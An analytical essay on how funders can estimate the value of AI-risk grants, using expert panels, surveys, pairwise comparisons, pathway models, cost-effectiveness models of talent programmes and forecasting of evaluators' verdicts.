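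In one crisis involving China, participants' estimates of the chance of a strike on a US state spanned twenty orders of magnitude. Yet participants ranked the steps fairly consistently across workshops, with the biggest gains coming from the last three. Respondents to the nuclear survey also agreed more on what would help than on how dangerous the world is.

The method itself produces part of this consistency, as the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges. If escalation could only go one step at a time, the chance of reaching the top would be the product of the probabilities of all the steps, so cutting any one of them by 1% would cut that chance by 1%. If some routes skip the early steps, cutting the probability of a later step has a larger effect because more routes pass through it. Participants only had to give probabilities for the direct steps, which may have encouraged them to think of escalation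 as a ladder.

Knowing which step mattered most didn't help participants decide what to do. At two of the workshops, the organisers told each participant which step offered the biggest gain by their own estimates, and asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled, and mostly suggested what they would have suggested anyway. Hotlines came up at all three workshops as a flawed but worthwhile measure. The early nuclear alert was a more promising target, because governments have experience with alerts and participants thought many alerts would happen before 100 more people had died. Panels seem better at judging existing policy proposals than at inventing new ones, so a funder should bring proposals for them to judge.

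The workshops found no link between expertise and how likely people thought escalation was, whereas experts in the larger survey put the risk five times as high as superforecasters did. These results don't really conflict, because the workshops had so few people and such a wide spread of answers that a fivefold difference would have been almost impossible to detect. Some workshop participants also had trouble with conditional probabilities, even after an explanation. Each workshop covered a different adversary, which the organisers later regretted because it made the results hard to compare.

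### AI policy in 2026

The largest recent panel on AI policy answered a much vaguer question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures and if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These are some of the average answers.

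| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack could cross the financial threshold without killing anyone, so these percentages are very little guide to the risk of extinction. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the people who rated each risk may have been those most worried about it.

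The bigger problem is that nobody knows which policies the "efforts" included. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they thought a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would mean little even to experts. They accept that participants may have imagined different policies. One expert may have pictured mandatory tests before release and another a voluntary code of conduct. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or how likely governments were to adopt them. A funder can conclude that AI experts think the risks can be reduced, but can't attribute any of the reduction to the testing law.

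The estimates are near a half often enough to be a little suspicious. The six nuclear policies were estimated to cut the risk by 50% or 42%, and the unspecified AI measures by 43% to 58%. People may say "about half" whenever they are asked what a sensible-sounding package would do. The nuclear panel gave different estimates for individual policies, so its "about half" is probably not just a default answer. We can't tell whether the AI panel's is, because everyone on it judged the same package. An organiser could test this by giving half the participants a deliberately weak package and seeing whether their estimates were lower.

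The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is more useful on adoption. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models were already out. Restricting one release is a much smaller step than passing a testing law, but the forecasts suggest that governments will probably act at some point with or without the funder's campaign. If so, much of the campaign's effect would come from getting a law passed sooner or getting a better one.

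The same survey's forecasts of catastrophe were 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% with slow progress. A law that slows AI down could reduce the risk by less than this 8-point difference, because the slow-progress forecast also covers cases where AI turns out to be hard to improve, which would make it less dangerous for the rest of the century. If a law held AI back until 2030 and then lapsed, developers might catch up within a few years, and most of the 8 points of risk would return.

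## How have panels valued alignment research and community-building?

The panels that judged policies could assume that a law took effect on a certain date and ask what followed. The funder's other two applicants offer no such definite event. One developer may use part of an alignment method, another may rediscover it under a different name, and its main effect may be to guide a later team towards a better approach. The fellowship would affect risk even less directly, because its graduates would first have to find jobs, do useful work and get somebody to act on it.

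There is also no agreed measure of success. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, argues that research on aligning superintelligent AI is judged by what other good researchers think of it, because the better test, whether it works, can't be used. Nobody can try a method on a superintelligent system before one exists. A panel of alignment researchers is therefore about the best judge available, but its answers will include any mistake the whole field is making.

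The usual response is to ask for relative value estimates. Panel members say that one project is worth, for example, three times as much as another, rather than how many basis points of risk it removes. If both projects reduce the same risk, people who disagree about the baseline can still agree on the ratio. But a ratio can't show whether either project is worth its cost. That requires an absolute estimate for at least one of them. If the alignment team's grant removes one basis point and is worth three times as much as the fellowship, the fellowship removes a third of a basis point.

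### Comparing research in pairs

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, NunoSempere (2022) asked six researchers to value 15 pieces of research, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two works at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs so that nobody could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

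The six put the works in fairly similar orders, but their ratios were much less consistent. Misha Yagudin judged one work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. The first should then be worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when the app showed Yagudin those two together, the answer was 33. NunoSempere combined such conflicting routes with a geometric mean, which for these two would be

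√(400 × 33) ≈ 115.

One of Gavin Leech's comparisons came to 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another, although Leech was trying to be consistent and mostly succeeded.

The researchers also disagreed about how much research varies in value. Fin Moorhouse rated the most valuable work about 100,000 times as valuable as the least (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Leech's estimates spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4 trillion to one. Leech defended such ranges in the comments by comparing a short wiki entry with the book *Superintelligence*. The entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers, concern a subject 1,000 times less important and make 1,000 times fewer new points, which together would make it 100 billion times less valuable. Another commenter cited an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than about fivefold. A funder who accepts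 Leech's range should spend nearly everything on finding the best project, rather than choose among decent ones almost at random, as the essay's estimate would allow.

Each person spent only an hour or two on the task, and more time would probably have removed some of the contradictions. But time alone might not solve a problem raised by Linch Zhang, one of the six. The value of research often depends on whether it caused one particular thing, such as a funder making a better decision, and Zhang had little intuition about that without studying each case. Jonas Moss later worked on the statistics of such comparisons in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. Better statistics can average out a person's random errors but can't replace missing facts about each case.

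### Nine grants from 2018

NunoSempere's next experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, was closer to the problem a funder faces. Six researchers, four of whom had taken part in the earlier exercise, valued the nine grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce AI risk. The grants included $100,000 for the research group AI Impacts, $429,770 for work on the global politics of AI at Oxford, and more than $1.1 million each for safety research at Berkeley and a class of AI fellows.

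The researchers estimated how much difference each grant had made, looking back. They were to value the grant and not the project, because a good project might have found the money elsewhere. They gave ranges that they were 90% confident in, and went through four stages:

1. They compared the grants in pairs with the app.
2. They built a tree of comparisons. They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, such as AI governance, and then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher.
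3. They looked at both sets of answers and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later, they discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points of value among them.

Not everyone completed every stage. One researcher skipped the tree, and another read notes of the discussion instead of joining it.

In many cases, a researcher's range for a grant from the pairwise comparisons didn't overlap with their range from the tree. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the right number, there would be at least an 80% chance (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) that both contained it and therefore overlapped. Because so many didn't overlap, either the ranges were far too narrow or the two methods led people to estimate different things. NunoSempere thought that even the final ranges were too narrow, perhaps because some participants gave a range for a grant's expected value instead of its actual value.

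After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, a second's from 48 to 90 and a third's from −16 to 54, and the other three ranges overlapped with all of these. This is only loose agreement, because the first range would overlap with almost any other, and the second and third share only the values from 48 to 54. The third range also includes negative values, which would mean the grant did harm.

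Many of the researchers assigned most of the value to a single grant and very little to several others. Before the discussion, one of them assigned 71% of the total to the Oxford grant, 21% to a scholarship grant for two researchers, and 8% to the other seven combined. The Oxford grant cost less than half as much as either of the two largest. If value is this concentrated, a funder gains much more from finding the best applicant than from ranking the rest correctly. But the researchers made these estimates about four years later, when they could see what had become of the people involved. Someone choosing among the nine in 2018 would have had more trouble picking out the Oxford group.

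### Negative values

People who work on AI risk often disagree about whether a project helps or harms. For example, research that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful and speed up their development. NunoSempere had planned to combine the estimates with geometric means and hadn't allowed for negative ones, which caused serious problems in the results.

If two people value a grant at 10 and −1, the geometric mean is the square root of −10, which isn't a real number. With three people, the formula gives a real number, but its sign can contradict the majority's view of whether the grant did good or harm. Estimates of 10, 10 and −1 give −4.6, and estimates of 10, −1 and −1 give +2.2. The ranges had a similar problem, because the software treated "1 to 10" as a distribution that can't go below zero.

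Arithmetic means work with negative numbers. In the comments on the earlier exercise, NunoSempere described switching to a mixture, which means picking a researcher at random and then drawing a value from that person's range. The average of a mixture is the arithmetic mean of the researchers' averages, so whoever gives the most extreme values has the most influence. Converting each person's values into shares of their total limits that influence, but it fails when the total is near zero. For example, someone who values two grants at 10 and −9 has a total of 1, so the shares are 1,000% and −900%.

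A funder can avoid most of this by asking separately how likely the project is to do more harm than good and how large the effect would be in each case.

### Does agreement after discussion mean anything?

The researchers may have agreed more after talking because they had shared what they knew, or because they deferred to whoever sounded most confident. NunoSempere mentions both possibilities and calls the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. That may slightly overstate its value, because the participants were friends or colleagues whose judgement NunoSempere trusted, and they had all read the same briefing before estimating anything. The briefing included some of NunoSempere's own opinions of the grants. The participants probably share many errors that an hour's conversation won't remove.

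As NunoSempere suggests, a second group working separately would be a better test, but nobody seems to have tried this. If its members had different friends, read a different briefing, and still gave most of the value to the Oxford grant, that would be real evidence.

The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in total, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. NunoSempere thought practice might reduce this to about one hour per grant, and estimated that one-half to two full-time workers could value the 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruist funders make each year. Their labor would cost little compared with the size of the grants. But NunoSempere recommends the method only for quick first estimates and for finding disagreements, and prefers explicit pathway models for important decisions.

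One participant also gave an absolute estimate, that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%. This is three basis points if it means 0.03 percentage points, but 0.06 basis points, a fiftieth as much, if it means 0.03% of the existing risk and that risk is 2%. A panel has to settle which is meant before using such a figure to convert its ratios into basis points, because the choice affects the value of every grant in the tree.

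### Rating research directions

It is easier to ask experts to rate whole fields of research. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did so. They rated each area from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed with two statements:

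- solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage (importance);
- an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress (tractability).

The area's "promise" was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, with a maximum of 25.

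| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 |
| Access control for AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

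Evaluation and monitoring generally scored well, and machine learning theory scored badly. The exact order means little, because the top area's perfect 5 for importance came from only three people. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third place. The score for detecting hidden abilities, with 16 raters, is much more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because those had even fewer than three ratings.

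Respondents may also have favored their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who were first authors on important papers in each area, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best. The team can't measure this bias because the answers were anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which the team calls a strong signal for funders. But researchers could be expected to think that something in their field is worth funding.

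Promise scores wouldn't become estimates of value even with more raters, partly because the scale can't show large differences. An expert who thinks solving one problem would cut the risk by 20% and solving another would cut it by 2% could strongly agree that each cut is significant. The top 15 areas scored between 17 and 21.25, so the best looks only 25% better than the fifteenth, but the researchers in NunoSempere's experiments often thought one project was worth ten or a hundred times as much as another.

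The two ratings also shouldn't be multiplied, because importance is about solving the whole problem and tractability is only about making measurable progress on it. If $10 million would take one area 1% of the way to a solution and another area 50%, experts could call both "significant, measurable" progress, and the product wouldn't show the fiftyfold difference. Asking about $10 million also disadvantages expensive projects. Access control scored poorly, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may need a larger and longer programme. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the AI security company Irregular, lists the most important and the most cost-effective priorities separately, and those rated most important tend to need governments or other large institutions.

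Ratings made without a budget constraint are even less useful for choosing among options. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, 51 experts rated how much they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do. On average, they agreed with every one. This may help a regulator identify uncontroversial rules, but it is little help to a funder who can't pay for all 50 practices.

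In late 2022, Rethink Priorities asked people familiar with longtermist work on AI governance how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that 107 of the 229 people contacted replied. An intermediate goal is more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a single project. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be one. The survey also asked respondents to estimate existential risk from AI, so it could show whether people who disagree about the risk also disagree about what to fund. MichaelA and MaxRa published the findings separately and asked readers to follow a policy on sharing them, which makes it harder to criticise the findings publicly. A favourable view of funding for a goal doesn't show how much to spend on it or whether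 a particular applicant would achieve it.

A funder who can ask experts only one question should ask them to divide $10 million among the areas and say what they expect each sum to achieve, because having to split a fixed amount keeps them from rating every area highly.

### From a fellowship to researcher-years

For the fellowship, a panel can break the problem into a chain:

added researcher-years = (people trained) × (share who enter the field with the fellowship − share who would have entered anyway) × (years each of them adds).

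Multiplying this by the value of a researcher-year gives the value of the programme.

Suppose the $10 million trains 200 fellows and 120 of them (60%) work on AI risk two years later. If 40% of equally good applicants (equivalent to 80 of the 200) would have entered the field without the fellowship, it changed only 40 careers. If half of those 40 took jobs that other capable people would have filled, it added 20 people to the field. If each stays for five years, that makes 100 researcher-years at $100,000 each. Salaries and overheads of $150,000 a year bring the full cost to $250,000 per researcher-year.

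If an average researcher-year removes 0.03 basis points of risk, the fellowship removes three basis points. Each basis point costs the funder $3.3 million, or $8.3 million with salaries included. NunoSempere's lower threshold of about $5.4 million lies between the two, so the decision could depend on whether the funder counts salaries paid by others. The 0.03 is a hundredth of what the participant in the grants experiment gave for a year of Christiano's work, if that figure was in percentage points, but it is probably still generous. NunoSempere's top-down figures for the whole AI safety community are consistent with anything from about 0.00001 to 0.2 basis points per researcher-year.

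The value of a researcher-year is therefore the least certain part of the chain, but the share of people who would have entered the field anyway is the easiest to get wrong through carelessness. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, found that none had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Without either, it is hard to distinguish a programme that picks people who would have succeeded anyway from one that helps them succeed. A follow-up of people who barely missed a place would help, though it wouldn't show what the programme did for its two or three strongest fellows, who may account for most of its value.

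If a fellow would have entered the field a year later without the programme, the programme adds one researcher-year, not five. If this were true of all 20 fellows, the programme would have added 20 researcher-years, and the funder would have paid $500,000 for each.

### What people say influenced them

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya reports that in 2023 the foundation Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing global catastrophic risks. They named the four things that had most influenced their careers, without choosing from a list. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 11% named the writing of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

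The survey is good evidence that such programmes reach people who later enter the field, and that those people remember them as important. It doesn't show how likely a programme is to change a participant's career, because it left out participants who didn't enter the field. The 82 people who named a university group would be about 2% of the students reached if the groups had reached 4,000, and about 0.2% if they had reached 40,000. Some of them may also have entered the field without the programme. Asya openly wants more people to do this work, and helps run the team that funds these programmes, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

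The stories that Asya collected also raise the problem of counting the same career more than once. Marius Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, later received a grant for AI safety research, went through the MATS mentoring programme, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. If he needed the book, the grant and MATS, then removing any one of them would have prevented his career in the field, so each would get full credit for it. Adding up their effects would then give three careers instead of one. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing credit, would give each of them a third.

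A funder deciding on a single grant should use the full effect, since that is what would be lost without the grant, but adding up the full effects of every grant in a portfolio would count some people several times.

### The price of a hire

Another way to value an extra person is to ask the leaders of organisations that employ such people. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* describes the 2018 round of a regular survey in which leaders of effective altruist organisations did this. They estimated how much money they would need right away to make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years. The median answers were several hundred thousand dollars for a junior hire and millions for a senior one.

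Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* split the question into three parts and put them to 25 people at a meeting of community-building leaders. The table shows their average answers.

| What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the job unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
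| An equally promising person not joining the community at all | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

A funder should choose carefully between the rows, because the two junior figures differ 23-fold. The top row is the closest guide if the fellowship only improves the pool from which organisations hire, while the bottom row is closer if it brings in people who would otherwise never have worked on such problems.

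Rethink Priorities estimates that a project would seem to justify a budget of $2 million if it brought in one typical junior hire a year who wouldn't have come otherwise, and that even a 10% chance of one recruit might justify $200,000. On that basis, the 20 people added by the fellowship would be worth about $41 million, four times the grant. The grant would break even if each person were worth $500,000.

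That margin is less reliable than it looks. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, so a few very high ones can dominate an average. The leaders had half an hour for the whole survey, and some said the questions were too hard. The question about the recruit also didn't specify whether to subtract the cost of their salary over their career.

The leaders also have an interest in giving high answers, because many of them recruit people or raise money for a living, and a high figure for a recruit makes their own work look more valuable. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on such careers, lists self-promotion and overconfidence among the reasons why the earlier figures may have been too high. It also notes that an organisation which raises money easily will ask for a lot to give up an employee, because extra money is of little use to it. Its answer then reflects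 how much money it has more than how good the employee is. Leaders also have some reason to give lower answers, since saying that staff matter much more than money may put off donors. 80,000 Hours thinks mistakes probably pushed the figures up, and advises against relying on the exact numbers.

Candidates can plausibly differ greatly in value. 80,000 Hours gives the example of three candidates whose work would be worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and who would each take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net values are $50,000, $10,000 and zero, so the best candidate's net value is five times the second's, although their work is worth 36% more.

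Organisations' actions are a better guide to how much they value hires than the figures they state. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) discusses why organisations that put such high values on recent hires weren't hiring faster. The cost of finding and training people partly explains this, but it also means that the stated values include the cost of replacing someone, which a new graduate of the fellowship wouldn't save them. A funder could test the figures by offering a few leaders a real choice between a grant and help in recruiting someone. It could also ask them to value other organisations' hires, whose value they have less reason to exaggerate.

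### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes, has made the most detailed attempt to quantify the whole chain. Its models estimate benefits in quality-adjusted research years rather than basis points of risk, because converting research into risk reduction would need strong assumptions. One quality-adjusted research year is a year of work by an average research scientist at peak productivity, done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to trick). Work by more able people or on more relevant subjects counts for more, and later work counts for less.

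Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* starts with a simple case. A programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years, on a relevant subject with the programme and an irrelevant one without it. The programme adds

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years,

or 58 per $1 million. The full models then allow for differences in jobs, ability, subject and timing.

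| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
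| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding an exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

In the model, one year of the scientist's work is worth 84 research years because the scientist is assumed to have ten times the average ability and to work on a subject ten times as relevant. The social event supposedly did almost twice as much good as the scientist for about a hundredth of the cost. Some events probably are extremely good value, since they cost little and a single conversation can change what a researcher works on. But this result depends on guesses about how many people changed direction, and a funder couldn't spend $10 million on social events and expect the same return. The Center for AI Safety calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", many of them made after a moment's thought. They don't seem to favour all of its own programmes, since its summer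 course is near the bottom of the table.

Much depends on how quickly research loses value over time. The model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, on the grounds that early researchers have more influence on a growing field. In the simple case, this discount alone reduces a 58-year career starting in two years to the equivalent of 2.9 years of work today, so the ten students add about 0.6 research years instead of 11.6. At that rate, a research year now is worth as much as six research years in eight years' time, which is about when an undergraduate nearing graduation might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year, because better AI systems will be available to study, would value a research year now at only 0.23 of those later years, a 26-fold difference. The discount rate matters less for comparing student programmes with one another than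 for comparing them with programmes for people who already do research.

The relevance of research subjects is even more contentious. The Center for AI Safety says that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The models therefore still depend on someone's valuation of alignment research, and the default values are the organisation's own opinions. They also assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so they would undervalue a fellowship whose graduates go into government.

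### What forecasters can be scored on

Most steps in the fellowship's chain raise questions that can be answered. A commenter on *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, who had recommended donating to one such programme, argued that the best measure of a talent programme is where its participants end up soon afterwards. Forecasters could predict this and the other early steps before the funder decides.

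| Step | Question | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | How many fellows will finish? | Within about a year |
| Careers | What share will work on AI risk two years later? | After about three years |
| Careers without the fellowship | What share of narrowly rejected applicants will do so? | After about three years, if someone follows them up |
| Time in the field | What share will still be there after five years? | After about six years |
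| Value of a researcher-year | How much does it reduce existential risk? | Never |

The funder can make the third question answerable by requiring the fellowship to keep in touch with rejected applicants. The question about careers needs a careful definition of "work on AI risk". Most people in the field would count a safety job at a company that builds frontier models, but anyone who thinks such companies make a catastrophe more likely might count it as a loss.

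Forecasters can predict whether a leading developer will use the alignment team's method by a given date, as FutureSearch's AI forecaster did for the proposals it examined. They can also predict how a separate panel will value the work in five years. That would test whether they can anticipate what informed people will think once the results are in, though the panel still won't be able to observe directly how much the research reduced the risk.

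## How can a few expert deep dives be combined with many quick forecasts?

A panel can cover every applicant, but its members have no time to look for some of the facts that a deep dive can turn up. No funder can afford a deep dive for every applicant.

Forecasters can read an expert's deep dive before forecasting, or make their own estimates for the steps in its argument. They can also predict what experts would conclude if they did a deep dive. Or a funder can collect estimates from the experts and the forecasters separately and average them.

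### Giving the panel the deep dive to read

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, argued in 2026 that panel forecasts work best alongside in-depth reports that lay out the main arguments. He would like each topic to have several such reports by experts who disagree, but notes that they often don't exist.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied past cases, interviewed experts and built a six-factor model to estimate the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. Six subject experts and five superforecasters then reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Righetti estimated that certain advances in AI would raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody added safeguards. The reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

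This looks like strong agreement, but the reviewers had Righetti's analysis in front of them, and nobody knows what they would have said without it. Readers don't always follow the author, though, as the superforecasters' reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI showed. A funder can find out how much a report moves its readers by collecting estimates twice:

1. The author puts the facts in one document and the opinions and final estimate in another.
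2. Panel members read the facts and give a first estimate, without discussion.
3. They read the author's opinions, discuss them and give a second estimate.
4. The funder pools the second estimates and keeps the first ones for comparison.

The briefing in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* mixed facts with opinions. Some participants complained about the opinions, and others found them useful. Afterwards, NunoSempere came to favour two documents, one for facts and one for opinions.

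The method takes 90 hours of panel time per grant if 30 people each spend three hours reading and discussing a report. The earlier experiments on aid programmes also found no evidence that extra background made forecasts more accurate. The method makes most sense for a large grant whose effect depends on technical details that panel members couldn't work out for themselves.

### Having the panel fill in the steps

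If a deep dive contains a pathway model, the funder can keep the model's chain of steps and replace the author's numbers with the panel's. Each panel member estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. The funder then pools the members' results.

Carlsmith's report had six steps. His *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares the superforecasters' medians with the report's original numbers.

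| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant kind of AI | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The damage grows into the disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
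| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. The biggest disagreement is about whether damage would grow into a complete loss of control. A funder who saw only the 5% and the 1% would miss this, and might commission more research on how hard alignment is instead. The last step is partly an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out, so a funder may prefer to answer it without the panel. Using Carlsmith's 95% for that step would raise the superforecasters' 0.2% to 0.5%.

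Their overall figure is five times the product of their medians, perhaps partly because the medians for different steps come from different people. The survey also covered a second problem, the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may forget to raise their estimate of a later step once they assume the earlier ones have happened, and they may avoid numbers close to 100%. Someone who gives 90% to each of six near-certain steps ends up with an overall probability of only 53%. The funder should therefore also ask each person for a direct overall estimate, and have them reconcile it with the product of their step estimates before anyone pools the answers.

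Someone also has to check the arithmetic. NunoSempere illustrated pathway models by building a quick one of how GovAI might reduce existential risk. GovAI had received the Oxford grant in the 2018 experiment, and its former director had since taken a senior strategy job at the AI company DeepMind. The model follows a single path, in which DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Britain before 2030 and GovAI's work makes a good outcome more likely. NunoSempere estimated each step first as a single number and then as a range.

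| Step | Single number | Mean of the stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 9% |
| It happens in Britain | 30% | 25% |
| DeepMind builds it | 90% | 89% |
| GovAI raises the chance that it goes well | 5 points (50% to 55%) | 2.6 points |
| Reduction in risk, recalculated | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| Reduction in risk, as published | 0.081% | 0.52% |

Both published results are wrong. The single numbers give

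12% × 30% × 90% × 5% = 0.16%,

or 16 basis points, twice the published figure. Multiplying by the initial 50% as well gives exactly 0.081%, which is probably what happened. The software reads each range as a skewed distribution with a 90% chance of containing the true value. Multiplying the means of those distributions gives 0.052%, or about 0.06% without the cap that stops probabilities from exceeding 100%. The published figure of 0.52% is ten times too high, which looks like a slipped decimal point. A few lines later it becomes 0.72%, and NunoSempere used that number to value GovAI at $7.2 billion to $72 billion.

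NunoSempere noticed that the second result was about six times the first, but expected estimates like these to vary by about a factor of ten. When calculated correctly, the ranges instead give a third of what the single numbers give. People who expect answers to vary tenfold can easily overlook a tenfold mistake. Many people have read the essay since, so publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will redo the calculations.

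The conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity still holds at the prices NunoSempere used, $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. At those prices, the corrected results are worth between about $500 million and $16 billion. At NunoSempere's later threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point, they are worth $28 million to $87 million.

The model would have other weaknesses even if its arithmetic were correct. The five-point improvement, which matters most, came mainly from that one appointment at DeepMind. The whole path has only a 3.2% chance of happening, and the model assumes that GovAI makes no difference if it doesn't happen. If GovAI improved the odds by 0.1 percentage points in the other 96.8% of cases, that would add nearly 10 basis points to the model's 16. Panel members who fill in a chain should therefore also estimate how much of the effect it leaves out.

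### Predicting what a deep dive would conclude

Deep dives can also make the forecasts for a large number of grants more accurate, even if experts study only a few of them. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, who later founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed that forecasters predict the verdicts of a trusted evaluator who would judge only a random sample. With 200 grants and 20 deep dives, it would work as follows:

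1. Forecasters predict the evaluator's verdict on all 200 grants, without knowing which ones the evaluator will study.
2. The funder draws 20 grants by lot.
3. The evaluator studies those 20 without seeing the forecasts.
4. The funder pays forecasters for their accuracy on the 20.
5. The funder uses the 20 verdicts to correct the forecasts for the other 180.

Forecasters have a reason to try hard on every grant because any of them might be drawn. But each grant has only a 10% chance, so the payment for an accurate forecast on a drawn grant must be ten times as large to give the same incentive as paying for forecasts on every grant. An evaluator who would normally spend 4 hours on each grant could spend 40 hours on each of the 20 drawn for the same total effort.

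Using an evaluator's verdict gets around the main obstacle to paying for forecasts about distant risks, because the verdict arrives within months even if the catastrophe would be decades away. The evaluator can also judge questions that no public record will settle. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen gives the example of a judge who decides ten years from now how much a policy added to GDP.

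#### The Foretold experiment

The forecasting platform Foretold tested the idea in 2019, and *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports the results. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She took ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution (for example, that Britain's laws were friendlier to industry than continental Europe's) and added one about the reliability of the whole book. She spent three minutes on each claim and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true.

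Nineteen forecasters, recruited mostly through effective altruism events and forecasting sites, then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after researching a claim for about 45 minutes. They gave full probability distributions and explained their reasoning in comments. Van Nostrand drew claims at random and evaluated eight in six hours. She later tested her consistency by spending another three hours on each of two of the eight claims and rescoring the other six from her notes a week later, and her verdicts hardly changed.

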